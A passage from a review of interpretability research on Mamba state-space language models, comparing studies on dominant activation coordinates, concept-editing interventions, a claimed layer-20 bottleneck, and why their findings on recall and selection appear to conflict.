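Coordinate 2107 is the clearest case of a dominant component in any of these models. It was typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate, and removing it left none of the 37 answers correct. Mamba-3 has a similar coordinate, but removing the largest coordinates in Mamba-1 left 22 of 27 answers correct.

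Coordinate 2107 may be important mainly because of its effect on scaling, rather than the information it carries. Mamba rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. This coordinate makes up about 85% of the stream's squared length, so deleting it would make every other coordinate about 2.6 times larger after rescaling. Fixing it at its average instead would leave the scale nearly intact and show whether changes in its value matter.

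Wang and Reid also tried to replace one concept with another, such as "Canada" with "Brazil", using two kinds of edit. The first swaps the amounts of the two concepts, and the second always moves away from the old concept and toward the new one. Suppose the activation is −0.5 along "Canada" and 0.2 along "Brazil", and the two directions are at right angles. The swap gives 0.2 along "Canada" and −0.5 along "Brazil", which weakens "Brazil". The second edit gives −1.0 and 0.7.

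With exchanges in Mamba-2's state, the new concept entered the top five predictions in 1 of 335 trials, compared with 258 with the second edit. The first result alone would have suggested that the state barely influences the answer. The table shows the results of the second edit in three models, first when the model only has to name the concept, then when it has to answer a question about it.

| Model | Naming: stream edited | Naming: state edited | Question: stream edited | Question: state edited |
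|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion | 93% | 65% | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 87% | 77% | 12 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5 billion | 98% | 91% | 0 of 90 | 16 of 90 |

In the naming task, random edits of the same size almost never worked. Edits to the stream worked better than edits to the state in all three models, but this doesn't fairly compare their influence because the sizes of the two kinds of edit are not comparable. Size clearly matters, since successes fell from 258 to 49 when the researchers limited the edits to Mamba-2's state to a small fixed size. Random edits still had no successes.

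The order was different for questions, where editing the state worked better in Mamba-3 and editing the stream worked better in Mamba-2. The edited model often named the new concept instead of using it. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, it might answer "Newton" when asked for a first name. The models' limited ability may partly explain the failures, since the three models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave 16 correct answers, but editing the stream and the state together gave none, so the two edits evidently interfere with each other.

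### A bottleneck in layer 20

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, place the critical component much nearer the output. They identified layer 20 of a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba as a bottleneck. By their measure, ablating its parameters changed the model's predictions by 813, compared with 1.0 for layers 19 and 21, yet its gradient was only about a tenth that of either neighbor. A saturated gate also has a small derivative but a large effect when removed. The researchers trace much of the bottleneck to the bias that sets the step size.

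Within that layer, the researchers looked for subspaces whose activity varied with the step size. These subspaces appear to be single coordinates, and 668 of the layer's 768 passed the test. They zeroed each one and measured how much less accurately the model predicted the next word. They then multiplied 435 of them by 5 and another 155 by 2. This changes 77% of the layer, which is hard to describe as a small set of dominant components.

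Mohan and colleagues report that the change improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. On RULER, which tests models on long prompts, the gain was about six points for the smallest Mamba and under two points for the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

Their test of the choice of layer is less convincing. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, changing layer 20 gave 72.5% accuracy and changing the neighbouring layers gave 59 to 69%. But the unaltered model also scored 72.5%, so changing layer 20 did not change accuracy. Elsewhere the paper reports that IFEval had the largest improvement of any benchmark, 17.5%, yet it puts the average improvement for the same model higher, at 23.32%. The two figures may use different units, but the paper does not explain why IFEval improved in that result and not in the layer test.

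The comparison between layers also favours layer 20, because Mohan and colleagues chose the multipliers for that layer and applied the same ones to the others. They trained a redesigned model that did better on long inputs, but it combined seven changes that they did not test separately, so its success can't confirm that layer 20 was the problem.

### Do these studies disagree?

Some of the apparent conflicts about where selection happens come from differences between the tasks, so both findings can be right. In the recall circuit of Koren and colleagues, the question comes after the facts, so the model has to store every pair and select one when it reads the state. The circuit selects entirely by matching B and C, and has no variable step size. In the phonebook task, the name comes first, so the model can select while writing to the state, which the step size controls.

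The same difference explains much of the dispute over memory size. Bick and colleagues attribute weak retrieval to the fixed size of the state, and Koren and colleagues prove that a model which must store many facts needs a large enough state. Yarden and colleagues found failures even when the model needed only one fact. A larger state would help a model store many facts, but when it needs only one, it also has to recognize the right entry in time.

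Other results conflict because the methods differ. Removing ten directions from Mamba-2's state changed none of the 37 correct answers, while changing the step sizes at ten tokens could determine whether the phonebook model succeeded. The first intervention removes a few directions from a very large memory, whereas the second changes how strongly every head writes the information that the answer requires. A random phone number cannot be worked out from anything else in the prompt.

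The evidence on individual heads is also compatible with the evidence on step sizes, because the phonebook experiment altered all heads at once. Its result could depend on a small group, like the four channels in Falcon-Mamba, or on hundreds of heads that each contribute a little, as the MMLU results for Llamba-8B suggest.

The findings about depth are harder to reconcile. Bick and colleagues found retrieval heads near the middle, in layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llamba-8B and layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba. The phonebook results suggest early and middle layers. Wang and Reid edited only the middle half of each network, so their interventions can't resolve the disagreement. Layer 20 of 24 is well outside this range, but Mohan and colleagues selected it with a general measure of how the model uses its parameters, not with a retrieval task, so the layer may matter for predicting words in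 general. Their finding is also the least secure of these because the steering results are inconsistent.

No two of these intervention studies used the same model on the same task. Researchers could test a single model on two versions of the phonebook task, one giving the name before the entries and the other only after them, and replace Δ, B and C separately in one head at a time. If the task explains why the studies' results differ, the largest effect should come from replacing Δ at the right entry when the name comes first, and from replacing C at the question when the name comes last.
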